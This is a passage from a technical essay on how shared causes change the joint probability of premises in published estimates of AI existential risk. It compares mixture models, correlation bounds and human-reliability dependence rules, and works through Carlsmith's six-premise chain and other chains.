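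A single condition is also not enough if, for example, competition and institutional competence vary separately and affect different premises. If a disaster leads governments to impose controls that prevent the next one, premise 4 affects premise 5 directly, so the model needs an arrow from premise 4 to premise 5. A larger network is worth the effort for someone deciding what to do about the risk. A funder choosing between two alignment techniques, for example, needs a model that includes both techniques and the ways each can fail.

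An author can check whether two states are enough by imagining that they already know which state holds. Suppose they know that alignment is very hard and then learn that premise 4 is true. If this would still substantially change their estimate for premise 5, the model is missing either another shared condition or a direct link between the two premises.

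## Writing the premises as a mixture of shared and independent causes

The model must preserve the unconditional probability the author assigned to each premise, whether the author uses a single β or names the shared condition. The pump formula changes these probabilities when the premises are likely.

Take a premise with p = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The shared cause makes it true with probability 0.05, and its own causes do so with probability 0.45. These add up to 0.5 only if the two never operate together. If they are independent of each other, both operate 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25% of the time, and the premise is true with probability

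1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.45) = 0.4775

The overlap is negligible for pumps, but it grows with both p and β. With β = 0.5, the probability of a premise set at 90% falls to 70% (own calculation), so raising β would also lower the probability of every premise.

A mixture model avoids this. It lists the cases the world might be in, gives each case a weight, treats the premises as independent within each case, and averages the results using those weights. The weights must add up to 1, and each premise's probability, averaged over the cases, must equal its unconditional probability. Many mixtures meet these conditions, and the four below differ in how the shared cause affects the premises.

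### One draw that settles every premise

In the joint-draw model, there is a probability of 1 − β that chance settles each premise separately. With probability β, one random draw settles them all. Suppose a computer picks a number at random between 0 and 1, and each premise is true if the number is below that premise's probability. For premises at 40% and 80%, a draw of 0.3 makes both true, 0.6 makes only the second true, and 0.9 makes neither true. Every premise is true when the number falls below the smallest probability, so

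P(all true) = β × (smallest p) + (1 − β) × (independent product)

Each premise has probability p whether a shared or an independent cause determines it, so changing β does not change p. For five premises at 50% and β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.031 = 0.078, which is 2.5 times the independent product (own calculation).

Here β is the probability that a single draw settles the whole chain. It is easier to ask people about β in terms of how much the truth of one premise raises the probability of another. If two premises each have probability p and one turns out to be true, the probability of the other rises from p to p + β(1 − p), so β is the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the probability moves. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.2, learning that one premise is true raises the probability of the other from 50% to 60%.

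The joint-draw model is the default in later calculations because it adds only one number and works for premises with different probabilities. Its weakness is that when the single draw operates, an unlikely premise can be true only if every likelier premise is also true. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022), a literature review from finance, calls this arrangement comonotonic and notes that it gives the highest probability of joint losses once the individual probabilities are fixed. The shared part of the model therefore links the premises as strongly as their individual probabilities allow, and β sets how often it applies.

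### A shock that makes every premise true

The closest relative of the pump model is a one-sided shock. With probability s, something happens that makes every premise true. Otherwise each premise is true independently, with a reduced probability q. To keep the premise at p, we need s + (1 − s)q = p, which gives

q = (p − s) / (1 − s)

P(all true) = s + (1 − s) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The shock cannot be more likely than the least likely premise, because it makes that premise true too. In the example with p = 0.5 and a shared part of 0.05, q must be 0.474 instead of 0.45. The probability that five such premises are all true is then 0.073 (own calculation).

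β can be defined in two ways in this model. One follows Rausand's definition of β as a conditional probability. For premises, this is s/p, the probability that the shock occurred given that a premise is true.

The other candidate definition of s comes from Fleming's split of the failure rate. That split is exact even when failures are common, because a component must survive both kinds of failure and the two survival probabilities multiply. Treating a premise as a component that "fails" when it becomes true gives s = 1 − (1 − p)^β. For a pump with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the two definitions give values of s within half a percent of each other. For a premise with p = 0.5 and the same β, they give 0.05 and 0.067 (own calculation).

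A shock can also make every premise false. In an AI argument, this might be a discovery that makes alignment easy, or a treaty that stops development early enough. If it has probability t, each premise must be true with probability p/(1 − t) when it does not happen, and

P(all true) = (independent product) / (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹

Here t cannot exceed the probability that the most likely premise is false. This version also raises the probability that all the premises are true, even though the shock itself prevents the catastrophe. This is because p is held fixed, so if every premise is false when the shock occurs, the premises must be more likely when it doesn't.

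### Premises that copy a shared state

In the joint draw and in both shocks, the shared cause reaches every premise at once. Copying lets it reach some and miss others. Suppose all the premises have the same probability p, and there is one shared state that is true with probability p. Each premise separately copies that state with probability β. Otherwise chance settles the premise on its own, again with probability p. A premise is then true with probability

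a = β + (1 − β)p if the shared state is true, and b = (1 − β)p if it is false,

and the probability for the whole chain is

P(all true) = p × aⁿ + (1 − p) × bⁿ

Statisticians use constructions like this to simulate correlated yes-or-no data. Jiang and Song (2020) credit Lunn and Davies with fast methods for this in 1998, and extend them to unequal probabilities in *A set of efficient methods to generate high-dimensional binary data*.

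Here β is the probability that a given premise depends on the shared state. Two premises are linked only if both of them copy it, which happens with probability β × β. This matters for the pairwise correlation ρ, which measures how strongly two premises go together. For two premises of equal probability, Fontana and Semeraro (2021), in *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions*, give the relation

P(both true) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

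Two premises that each have probability p and have correlation ρ are both true with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). This equals the independent product p² when ρ = 0 and p when ρ = 1, because the premises are then either both true or both false. The joint-draw model gives βp + (1 − β)p² for a pair, which rearranges to p² + βp(1 − p), so its correlation is β. The copying model gives p² + β²p(1 − p), so its correlation is β².

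### Two states with separate probabilities

The two-state model drops β altogether. A shared condition holds with probability w, and each premise has a probability a if it holds and b if it does not:

P(all true) = w × (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) + (1 − w) × (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ)

with w × a + (1 − w) × b = p for each premise.

The testers and the auditor in the first worked example follow this model, with the subtlety of the fault as the condition. The strength of the link between two premises depends on the gaps between a and b. The probability that both premises are true exceeds the product of their individual probabilities by w(1 − w)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂). For the testers and the auditor, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.8, so the excess is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49 (own calculation).

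Signoret and Leroy (2020), in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures*, describe the hardware version as a "lineage" dependency, in which all the components come from a good batch or a bad one. A bad batch raises every component's failure probability, without any single event striking them all at once as a flood would. The difficulty of alignment is more like a bad batch. Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, use a related structure to get probabilities from language models. Their network puts a hidden yes-or-no variable behind each group of related factors, because treating the factors as independent distorts the estimate.

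Copying and both shocks are special cases. The all-true shock has a = 1 for every premise, the all-false shock has b = 0 in the state where the shock occurs, and copying has w = p. The joint draw generally needs more states. When the premises have equal probabilities, it has three: every premise true, every premise false, and every premise independent.

The probabilities assigned to the premise and the shared cause limit the choice of *a*. If alignment is very hard with probability 50% and a premise has an unconditional probability of 40%, the premise's probability given very hard alignment cannot exceed 80%, because 0.5 × 0.8 accounts for all of the 40%. An author who finds 80% too low has to raise the 40% or lower the 50%.

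### What "20% shared" means

Someone who describes the premises as "20% shared" could mean any of these models. The table applies the phrase to five premises, each with a probability of 50%. If the premises were independent, the probability that all five are true would be 0.031 (own calculation).

| Meaning of "20% shared" | Correlation between two premises | All five true |
|---|---|---|
| Joint draw: one draw settles everything with probability 20% | 0.20 | 0.125 |
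| All-true shock: it occurs in 20% of the cases where a given premise is true | 0.11 | 0.116 |
| All-true shock: it makes up 20% of the failure rate | 0.15 | 0.142 |
| Copying: each premise copies the shared state with probability 20% | 0.04 | 0.044 |

A shared fraction of 20% multiplies the independent product by four under the joint draw, but increases it by about 40% under copying. Each premise would have to copy the shared state about 45% of the time for the premises to reach a correlation of 0.20.

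Reliability engineers rarely have to choose between the definitions in the first three rows. For pumps that fail 1% of the time, with β = 0.1, all three give a correlation of about 0.10, but copying gives 0.01 even in this case.

The joint draw suits an author who means "there is a 20% chance that one fact decides the whole argument", while copying suits one who means "about a fifth of what decides each premise is a common factor". The second statement is much weaker, because the common factor makes the whole chain true only if it decides every premise at once. If an author reports β without the model, readers can't tell which was meant.

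### Five premises with the same correlation

Reporting the correlation instead of β removes only some of this ambiguity. For example, five premises could each have a probability of 50%, with a correlation of 1/3 between every pair, so that any two are both true one time in three. Two other models are useful for comparison because statisticians use them widely.

In the one-factor Gaussian model, each premise has a hidden score that combines a shared factor with its own noise, both normally distributed. The premise is true if its score falls below a threshold, which the author sets so that the premise has probability p. In credit risk, the events are defaults instead of true premises, and the shared factor is usually the state of the economy. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) relates this threshold model to mixtures and considers versions in which the hidden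 scores follow the shared factor more closely at low values than at high ones.

The premises are less strongly correlated than their hidden scores. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, simulated three events with target correlations of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80, and set the hidden correlations to those same values. The simulated events had correlations of 0.05, 0.21 and 0.57. For premises that each have a 50% probability, a hidden correlation of 1/3 gives an actual correlation of 0.22, and an actual correlation of 1/3 requires a hidden correlation of 0.5 (own calculation).

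In the beta-binomial model, the premises share one unknown probability. The model draws this probability from a beta distribution, one of a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, and then makes each premise true independently with that probability. The beta distribution is unrelated to the β of the beta-factor model. An average of 50% and a correlation of 1/3 require the flat beta distribution, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

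In this case, the model is equivalent to drawing six random numbers between 0 and 1, one for the shared probability and one for each premise, and counting a premise as true if its number is below the shared one. All five premises are true only if the shared number is the largest of the six, which has a probability of 1/6. With a hidden correlation of 0.5, the Gaussian model makes the same comparison using six normally distributed numbers, so it also gives 1/6. For most other settings, the two models give different probabilities.

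The table compares all the models (own calculation). The last column gives the probability of the fifth premise if the first four are true.

| Model | Setting | All five true | Uplift | Fifth, given the first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | correlation 0 | 0.031 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Shock making all false | t = 0.25 | 0.099 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Copying | β = 0.58 | 0.153 | 4.9 | 79% |
| One-factor Gaussian | hidden correlation 0.5 | 0.167 | 5.3 | 83% |
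| Beta-binomial | flat distribution | 0.167 | 5.3 | 83% |
| Joint draw | β = 0.33 | 0.188 | 6.0 | 90% |
| Shock making all true | s = 0.25 | 0.253 | 8.1 | 98% |

In every model except independence, learning that one premise is true raises the probability of any other from 50% to 67%. The models differ once two or more premises are known to be true. With the all-false shock, one true premise rules out the shock, so the remaining premises stay at 67% however many others turn out to be true. With the all-true shock, each true premise is further evidence that the shock happened, and after four of them the shock is almost certain.

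The difference between the two shocks is large enough to matter in an argument about AI. One person might think there is a 25% chance that some fact removes the whole problem, while another thinks there is a 25% chance that some fact makes every safeguard fail. Even if they agree on all five probabilities and all ten correlations, the second person's probability of catastrophe will be 2.6 times the first's. Asking each of them how likely the fifth premise is, assuming the first four are true, would reveal their disagreement.

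### Why the correlation does not settle the answer

For two premises, the individual probabilities and the correlation determine the joint distribution. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) shows that every joint distribution of two events with given probabilities is a weighted average of the two extreme ones, so a single number specifies it. Five premises have 32 combinations of true and false, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so specifying their joint distribution takes 31 numbers. The five premise probabilities and ten pairwise correlations provide only 15, which leaves 16 undetermined.

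Multiplying the probabilities of three premises can give the wrong probability that all are true, even if every pair is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, premise 1 is that the first lands heads, and premise 2 is that the second does. All three premises are true 25% of the time if premise 3 is that the coins match, and never if premise 3 is that they differ. Either way, each pair is independent and each premise has a probability of 50%, so multiplying gives 12.5%.

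For the five premises in the table, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.306 (own calculation). It is 0 if, for example, none is true 11 times in 36, exactly three are true 10 times, and exactly four are true 15 times, with every choice of three or four equally likely. Each premise is still true half the time, and each pair still has a correlation of 1/3. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) shows that such a construction is valid, because any distribution for the number of true events corresponds to a model that treats all the events alike.

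No shared condition of the kind described so far could produce that pattern. If the premises are interchangeable, and independent once the condition is known, the range narrows to between 0.099 and 0.253 (own calculation). The two shocks give the ends of this range, so the table spans all the values such a mixture can produce at this correlation. The joint draw gives 0.188, somewhat above the middle.

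Lagos and Ávila (2026) found a similar spread in models of hardware in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*. They set six models of shared failure to the same pairwise beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failure rate due to events that also disable a given other component. In a system of 30 components with that factor at 50%, the average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.9 to 15 across the models.

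In the model with the lower average, every shock disables all 30 components. Most failure events in that model affect a single component, but about 3% of first events disable all 30. In the model with the higher average, each shock disables each component with probability one half, and the chance of losing all 30 in the first event is about one in a billion (own calculation). The average number of shared failures is therefore a poor guide to the probability that everything fails, which is the quantity required for a chain of premises.

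### Limits that hold for any dependence

Some limits apply whatever the model. The upper one is the ceiling used earlier, the probability of the least likely premise. In the other direction, the probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Together these give

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ smallest p

with 0 as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative. For five premises at 50%, the range is 0 to 0.5, which rules out very little. For five at 90%, it is 0.5 to 0.9, against an independent product of 0.59 (own calculation). When the premises are all very likely, even the most unfavourable dependence cannot make their joint probability small.

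The same limits restrict the correlation when two premises have different probabilities. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) includes a proof that the correlation cannot exceed

ρ(max) = (smaller p − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For premises at 40% and 95%, like the last two in Carlsmith's chain, the maximum correlation is 0.19 (own calculation). However dependent the two premises are, the second will be true and the first false most of the time. In the joint-draw model, the correlation between two premises is β times their maximum possible correlation. With β = 0.2, this pair therefore has a correlation of only 0.04, compared with 0.2 for two equally probable premises.

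Correlations that are each possible on their own can also be impossible in combination. Wong and Ben Chaouch tried to simulate three events with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 60%, and each of their three target correlations was possible on its own. But under those targets, the third event almost always occurs when the first does, and the second almost always occurs when the third does. The first and second would then have to occur together nearly 20% of the time, but the target correlation between them implies 16%, so no model can satisfy all three targets (own calculation).

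An author who estimates correlations pair by pair could easily choose a set that is equally impossible. Wong and Ben Chaouch offer a linear program that either finds a joint distribution with the requested values or proves that none exists. A mixture never needs this check, because its correlations are derived from a joint distribution.

### When the independent product is a lower bound

All the mixtures in the table give a higher probability than the independent product, and a theorem states when this must happen. Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined a strong form of positive dependence, called association, in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), a report for Boeing's research laboratories. They set out the general theory in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

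Some quantities computed from a set of variables, such as the number of true premises, never go down when one of the variables goes up. The variables are associated if any two such quantities have a covariance of at least zero, so the two do not tend to move in opposite directions. Three steps lead from this definition to premise chains.

1. Independent variables are associated.
2. Quantities that never go down when associated variables go up are themselves associated. Suppose that the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the strength of competition are independent, and that each premise also has some independent luck of its own. If raising any of these can turn a premise from false to true but never from true to false, the premises are associated.
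3. "Premise 1 is true" and "premises 2 to n are all true" are both quantities of the required kind. Their covariance is at least zero, so P(all true) is at least P(1) × P(2 to n all true). Repeating the step for premise 2, then premise 3 and so on gives

P(all true) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

By the same argument, the premises are all false at least as often as independence would imply. The shared conditions need not be independent of one another, as long as they are associated. For example, strong competition probably speeds up progress, and the argument still holds with a link in that direction.

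The theorem requires each condition to shift the probabilities of all the premises it affects in the same direction. The four conditions identified in Carlsmith's report meet this requirement on the reading given earlier, since each makes premises more likely or leaves their probability unchanged. A condition that makes one premise more likely and another less likely violates it, as when an obvious danger weakens the incentive to build the system. In a two-state model, an author can check the requirement by confirming that a is at least as large as b for every premise.

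Positive correlations between the premises do not guarantee that their joint probability is at least the independent product. Esary and colleagues show that a covariance of at least zero implies association for two true-or-false variables, but this fails for longer chains. In the construction where the five premises are never true together, every pair has a correlation of 1/3, yet the joint probability is zero, below the independent product of 0.031. To rely on the lower bound, an author therefore needs a reason to believe that shared conditions shift all the premises in the same direction.

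The bound, like the mixtures, applies only to unconditional probabilities.

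## Checking whether the stated probabilities already include the dependence

A published premise chain usually gives one percentage per premise. If those percentages are unconditional, a mixture can add the effect of a shared condition. If they are correct conditional probabilities, they already include that effect, and adding β would count the dependence twice.

Engineers who study operator mistakes often work with conditional probabilities. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, trace sequences of human errors through a tree in which each branch's probability is conditional on the branches before it. They point out that any error in the result comes from estimating these probabilities badly, not from multiplying them.

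In one of their examples, a technician sets up test equipment to calibrate three instruments. The setup is wrong 1% of the time. When it is, the first instrument appears to need adjusting, so the technician adjusts it. When the second appears to need adjusting too, nine times in ten the technician becomes suspicious and rechecks the equipment. Otherwise, the technician miscalibrates the second and third instruments as well. The probability of three miscalibrated instruments is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001, compared with one in a million for three independent errors at 1% each. A single shared cause explains the difference, but the calculation contains no β because the conditional probabilities already include the effect of the bad setup.

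### The same percentages read in two ways

Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is very hard. For each of premises 3 to 5 in Carlsmith's chain, the table gives one probability if alignment is very hard and another if it isn't. These figures are invented, but their averages match his credences (own calculation). The other three premises keep his figures in both cases.

| Premise | Very hard (40%) | Not very hard (60%) | Average | Given the earlier premises |
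|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment much harder | 70% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 80% | 55% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 61% | 26% | 40% | 53% |

Take Carlsmith's numbers as unconditional first, so that they are the averages in the fourth column. If the premises were independent, the total would be 5.1%. Under the two-state model, premises 3 to 5 are all true with probability

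0.4 × (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.61) + 0.6 × (0.20 × 0.55 × 0.26) = 0.154

Multiplying by 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 for the other three premises gives 7.6%. A joint draw over all six premises gives the same probability when β is about 0.07.

An author could also have started from the last column. Learning that premise 3 is true raises the probability that alignment is very hard from 40% to 70%, so the probability of premise 4 is 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 55% = 72.5%. Learning that premise 4 is also true raises the probability that alignment is very hard to 77%, which makes the probability of premise 5 53%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by the other three again gives 7.6%, with no mixture needed.

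Applying β = 0.07 to that product would be a mistake. The joint-draw formula would then give 0.07 × 0.40 + 0.93 × 0.076, or 9.9%, which is 30% too high.

Carlsmith's percentages are conditional, so if he estimated them well, his total of 5.1% needs no correction. If the gaps between the two states are the same as in the table, his conditional probabilities of 65% and 40% for premises 4 and 5 correspond to unconditional probabilities of about 58% and 27%. Treating the premises as independent would then give a total of 3.0%, and the shared condition would raise it to 5.1% (own calculation). His published figures would already include that increase.

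An author might also raise premises 4 and 5 only half as far as the table requires, to 69% and 46.5%. The total would then be 6.3% instead of 7.6% (own calculation), and a correction should add only the missing 1.3 percentage points. The right size of the correction therefore depends on how far people move their estimates when they try to condition.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters don't adjust the probability of each stage far enough when they assume the earlier stages have been passed. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it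 at 74%.

Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy and divides it into three problems:

1. People multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule find it hard to update far enough on an event they have only imagined.
2. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so that not every listed stage has to happen.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so listing more stages drives the total towards zero.

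A shared fraction can help only with the first problem. If an author gives 50% to a premise that should get 90%, the total will be too low even with independent premises, and the author should fix it by changing that number. Using β to compensate would give roughly the right total for the wrong reason, and the correction would not work for a chain with better estimates.

The Silver example is weaker evidence for the first problem than it looks. By late March, traders knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages. For example, they knew how many delegates he had, which Silver could not have included when he imagined the same four successes in August. The last two stages also don't account for most of his low figure. If he had given them a combined 74% and left the other four at 50%, his forecast would have been 4.6% (own calculation). Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later encyclopedia-style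 version of the argument, concedes that a low advance probability may have been reasonable and calls the fallacy "purported".

Yudkowsky's second example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that estimated the chance that cryonics works. (Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along, as a footnote in the original post explained. For instance, he had thought it unlikely that running a simulated copy of him would be too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

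But Kaufman accepted that it is "really hard" to imagine having seen the earlier stages happen, and counted this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described the difficulty more exactly. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that happened, the cause would probably be something besides luck, such as cryonics having become large and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Someone estimating about thirty separate probabilities can't search for every such cause and adjust each later number to fit.

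In mixture terms, the commenter is describing a shared condition that is improbable at first and becomes plausible only once the early stages have succeeded. Such a condition is easy to miss, because an author who starts by asking which facts might link the premises will tend to list the likely ones.

Kaufman still defended the method. Businesses use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will end up buying something, and he thinks it works much better there than guessing the final figure directly. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which ran geopolitical forecasting tournaments, used it "all the time". These are reasons not to treat every multi-stage estimate as a fallacy. But a business can estimate the conditional probabilities by counting how many visitors to one page went on to the next. Nobody can do that for AI premises, so success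 with websites is little evidence that people condition well on imagined events.

### Two authors who say they conditioned

Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy when he wrote his review and said he wasn't committing it, because he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He argued that in Silver's case, a candidate who has passed three stages seems very likely to pass the rest, whereas even if AI systems are misaligned and there are no warning shots, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He added that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities that an argument needs.

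Harms replied that saying you have conditioned doesn't mean you have, and accused the blogger of all three of Yudkowsky's problems. He cited as new evidence a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step". An outside view estimates a probability from general experience with similar questions, ignoring the details of the case. Harms considers this illegitimate for a late stage in a chain, because the stage exists only within a detailed story the author has chosen to tell.

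To show what goes wrong, he splits humanity's survival into a hundred yearly stages. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% a reasonable chance of surviving superintelligence that year, given survival until then. Using 99% for every year makes disaster look likely, with a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century. But surviving one year is evidence that the danger is smaller than feared, so the figures for later years should rise above 99%. Leaving them at 99% overestimates the risk.

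Who is right depends on the stage. Harms has a good case on stage 3, because it overlaps with stage 2. If the chance that the more sophisticated methods fail should be 60% instead of 30%, the total doubles from 2.6% to 5.2% (own calculation). The blogger's defence works better for stage 5. Whether a superintelligence could kill everyone depends mostly on how powerful it is, and we learn little about its power from the failure of alignment. A single β for the whole chain would correct both stages, though only stage 3 clearly needs it.

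Carlsmith was more worried about his own estimates. He warned that authors may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so may treat the premises "as less correlated than they are". As a partial check, he restated his argument with three premises in place of six:

- APS systems become feasible: 65%.
- Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy: 35%.
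- Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, the same as before. If splitting the later part of the argument into separate premises had made him update too little, we would expect the merged version to give a higher total, but its total is slightly lower. However, he already knew his first answer and tried to keep the versions consistent. He said the exercise probably did little to remove bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The check would be more informative if one group estimated the short version and another group the long one. He also noted that a shorter argument can hide how many separate things have to be true.

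Carlsmith's explanations of premises 4 and 5 are more useful evidence. He expects warning shots, so premise 4 requires that people failed to respond to them adequately. That failure bears on premise 5, which he doubts partly because it's possible that the world "gets its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage. He does write that things look dire by then, so he has updated to some extent, but he doesn't say what probability he would have given premise 5, instead of 40%, without assuming premise 4.

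### Evidence from experiments

Psychologists have also found the opposite error. In experiments that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people overestimated the probability of conjunctions, which are events that require several things to happen. If authors did the same with AI premises, their intuitive estimates of the overall probability would be too high, and multiplying the premises' probabilities would be a useful check.

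The two errors can coexist. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help to explain why people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities of a chain of independent events. Perhaps success at one step in everyday life is usually evidence of success at the next, so a person who reduces the total only a little for each extra step would often be about right, but would go wrong when the steps are independent.

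A person who overestimates the probability of a conjunction as a whole could still underestimate its conditional probabilities when asked for them one at a time. Estimating the whole takes a single judgement, while estimating the conditional probabilities requires imagining a sequence of surprising events and revising one's beliefs after each. Neither Bar-Hillel's result nor correlation between different forecasters' answers shows how well people do this. Forecasters' answers can be correlated however well or badly each of them conditioned.

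This bias is plausible, but its size is unknown. That justifies testing how sensitive a total is to under-updating, but not raising every published estimate.

### A rule for successive human errors

Human-error analysts have a ready-made rule for such a test. When an operator makes one mistake, the next becomes more likely, and there are seldom data to show by how much. Swain and Guttmann reduce the possibilities to five levels of dependence: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. If a task has a basic error probability p when considered alone, its error probability after a failure on the task before it is

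β + (1 − β)p

with β = 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. Zero and complete dependence correspond to β = 0 and β = 1. The formula moves p a fraction β of the remaining distance to certainty, as the joint draw does for two equally probable premises. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, allow analysts to round the result to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5, but only when p is 1% or less. Premises need the full formula.

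Swain and Guttmann chose the three values by judgement. They first tried dividing the scale into quarters, but found that "low" dependence then gave results much too far from independence, so they chose smaller values that gave believable results for nuclear plants. They describe the values as interim and tell analysts to use data or a direct estimate when either is available. Herberger and Boring object that the levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently.

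To choose a level, Swain and Guttmann consider how close two tasks are in time and place, how similar the people are, and whether the operator thinks of the tasks as one job. Their example is someone checking a tax return. Adding up a column of figures a second time has high dependence on the first attempt if done in the same direction, and low dependence if done in the opposite direction. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic almost independent, but the person will probably still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

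In a premise chain, a true premise corresponds to a failed task. The table applies the rule to the two published chains, assuming that the stated probabilities are conditional but were updated too little on the earlier premises (own calculation). The first premise's probability does not change, because no premise comes before it.

| β | Carlsmith, premises 2–6 raised | Carlsmith, only premises 4 and 5 raised | Bentham's Bulldog, stages 2–5 raised |
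|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 5.1% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 1/20 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| 1/7 | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| 1/2 | 23% | 11% | 24% |

Low and moderate dependence change Carlsmith's total by less than a factor of two. High dependence raises it more than fourfold if it applies to every later premise, but only about twofold if it applies just to premises 4 and 5, where the shared conditions have the most influence. The blogger's total rises faster because its failure probabilities, 30% and 40%, are further below 100%.

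The two-state example raised premise 4 from 65% to 72.5% and premise 5 from 40% to 53%. Each increase is about 21% of the remaining distance to certainty, which suggests that a specific shared condition might fall between moderate and high on this scale. The same example needed β = 0.07 for a joint draw over all six premises, and would need 0.17 for a joint draw over premises 3 to 5 alone (own calculation). Using 0.07 in the handbook's rule would therefore correct far too little.

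The rule is unsuitable for unconditional probabilities. With β = 1/2, Carlsmith's first three premises would all be true with probability 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 41%. This is impossible if premise 3 has an unconditional probability of 40%, because all three premises cannot be true more often than premise 3 is. The result also depends on the order of the premises. A premise at 80% followed by one at 40% gives 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%, while the reverse order gives 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% (own calculation). Swain and Guttmann acknowledge this effect for tasks with different error probabilities, but it matters less there because the probabilities they combine are usually similar.

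The rule also considers only the task just before. It raises the probability of the fifth premise no more after four true premises than after one, although four are usually stronger evidence of a shared condition. For five premises at 50% with β = 1/3, the rule gives a joint probability of 0.5 × (2/3)⁴ = 0.099 (own calculation), compared with 0.188 for the joint draw at the same β. Analysts at nuclear plants partly offset such omissions by choosing the higher level whenever they are unsure. That is sensible in a safety assessment, but it would bias an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

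In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling proposes a method that avoids these problems. The analyst lists the conditions that could affect both tasks, such as good, fair and poor working conditions, and averages over them:

P(A and B) = Σ P(condition) × P(A | condition) × P(B | A and condition)

This model extends the two-state model by allowing more states and adding a direct link from A to B. It separates the two kinds of dependence that the rule combines. For premises 4 and 5, the states could be levels of alignment difficulty, and the direct link could represent governments reacting to the first disaster. Easterling warns that the conditional probabilities will probably be the hardest numbers to estimate, but people can at least argue about them one at a time.

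### Questions for the analyst

The following questions help to establish whether a particular chain needs a correction.

1. *Does the author state the earlier premises as given?* If not, and nothing in the reasoning implies it, the percentages are probably unconditional. The analyst can then apply a mixture to the premises that share a condition.
2. *What probability would the author give the premise on its own?* An author who gives the same figure with and without the earlier premises, but also believes that a shared condition affects them, has not conditioned. In the two-state example the figures for premise 5 should be 40% alone and 53% given premises 3 and 4.
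3. *Do the author's reasons for doubt survive the earlier premises?* A hope that rests on a method which has already failed, or on institutions which have already responded badly, needs either a new argument or a smaller weight.
4. *How likely is the shared condition once the earlier premises are true?* In the example, the probability that alignment is very hard should rise from 40% to 77% before the author considers premise 5. An author who still has 40% in mind has updated too little, and should estimate premise 5 again from the higher figure.

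If the answers show that the author conditioned fully, the analyst should multiply the stated probabilities and leave β out. If the analyst cannot ask the author and the published reasoning doesn't show whether the author conditioned fully, the analyst can give the product of the stated probabilities alongside the handbook's adjusted figures, and say that the adjusted figures assume the author updated too little.

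## Calculating the effect on five and six premises

How much a shared condition changes the total depends on both β and the chain. The calculations below treat every stated percentage as unconditional. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog meant theirs to be conditional, so the results for their chains apply to a reader who holds the same numbers but estimated each premise without assuming the others. The calculations use the joint draw model, in which a single random draw settles the whole chain with probability β, except in one comparison with copying.

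### One calculation in full

Take the six percentages from Carlsmith, with β = 0.1.

1. The smallest probability is 0.40, which belongs to premises 3 and 5.
2. The independent product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514.
3. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.0400.
4. The independent part is 0.9 × 0.0514 = 0.0462.
5. The total is 0.0400 + 0.0462 = 0.0862.

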